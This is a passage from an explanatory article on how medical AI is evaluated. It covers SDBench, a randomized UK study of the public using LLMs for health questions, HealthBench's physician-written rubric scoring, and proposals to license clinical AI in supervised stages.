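Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a trivial condition, so the preprint could not measure false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease. A system that finds 83% of them, but also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other patients, would make about 17 correct diagnoses of serious disease and 49 false ones.

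The gatekeeper in SDBench is also easier to question than a real patient, because it answers in clinical language and leaves nothing out through forgetfulness or embarrassment. Test results arrive immediately, and SDBench counts the price of each test but not the pain, the risk or a two-week wait for a scan. The benchmark does not test treatment.

Real cases remove some of these limits. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Its cases included patients already treated in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team graded the diagnoses at three points, from arrival to admission. But other people had already questioned and examined those patients.

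Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. According to EconoTimes, the company gave no start date, but 박 reports that the work has begun.

### When members of the public ask the questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of what happens when an ordinary person gives the model its information. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever source they liked.

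| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group. Many left important details out of their messages, so the model was answering a different case from the written one. The model mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their final answer, perhaps because they couldn't tell which of the model's suggestions were relevant.

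The team also had language models play the participants. These simulated users did much better than the real ones, so any benchmark in which one model plays the patient for another may overestimate how well the tested model would do with real patients. Simulated patients tend to describe symptoms in an orderly way and to notice what matters in the reply.

All three models are old, and newer ones may generate better questions before giving an answer. The participants were also healthy people acting out a story, and someone with actual chest pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. Still, the design is easy to repeat with any new model, and companies that offer medical advice to the public should have to report the gap between the two rows of the table.

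### Physician-written criteria instead of exam categories

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) consists of 5,000 conversations about health and does not use the exam's categories. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain, with 262 physicians contributing in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

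An invented example shows the effect. A man writes that his chest has felt tight since morning. The criteria give 10 points for telling him to seek emergency care, 5 for asking whether the pain spreads and 3 for plain language, and take away 8 for saying that it is probably stress. A reply that sends him to hospital in plain words, but adds that it is probably stress, earns

(10 + 3 − 8) / 18 = 28%

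On a licensing exam, "seek emergency care" would have been the keyed answer, and the reply would have received full marks. HealthBench also sorts its criteria under headings such as accuracy, completeness and communication, so a single reply contributes to more than one score and nobody has to decide whether the whole question is mainly about diagnosis.

When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 scored 60%. GPT-5 scored 46% on a harder subset of 1,000 conversations in August 2025. Newer models have replaced all three. Unlike a pass mark, these percentages don't correspond to a level of competence that a licensing board has defined.

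HealthBench's grading method has drawbacks. A language model applies the criteria, which carries the same risks as using the examiner in MedQA-CS, and long replies have more chances to meet the criteria. HealthBench also grades only the last reply in a conversation whose earlier turns are fixed, so a model can earn credit for asking a good question but never has to use the answer.

### Licensing a medical AI in stages

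If one exam can't establish fitness to practise, evaluators could copy the whole route that doctors take. *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Blumenthal and Patel, 2024) proposes something like this, arguing that regulators should treat generative AI in medicine less like a device and more like a clinician. A model would pass a written exam, then simulated consultations, then a period of supervised work. It would then be permitted to do a limited range of tasks and be reassessed regularly.

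Sun and colleagues describe how the supervision might change. At first, health professionals would check everything the system produces. Later, evaluators would predict how well it will do on each case. The hospital would accept the output where success is clear, reject it where failure is likely, and ask a person to decide the borderline cases. This requires good predictions, and today's exam scores are too weakly tied to clinical work to provide them.

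A deeper objection is that the human stages assume the candidate is a person. A resident remembers last week's mistake, knows they can lose their licence, and will be the same resident next month. A company can replace a model overnight, and one model can repeat the same mistake in a thousand hospitals before anybody notices. A model can't be sued or struck off, so the law has to place responsibility on the developer, the hospital or the doctor who relied on it, and each has reasons to blame the others. Sun and colleagues also caution that the traits tests measure in people may not exist in the same form in an AI system.

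Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A senior doctor reading a model's plan will notice a wrong drug more easily than a missing test, and most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

Although a hospital can't rely on a model's conscience, it can still use these stages to count the model's errors, and it can re-examine a model far more often than a doctor would accept. Ruling out rare errors takes many cases. If a model works through 300 supervised cases without a severe error, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 patients a week, that could still mean nearly 100 severe errors a week. The hospital also has to start the count again when the developer changes the model.
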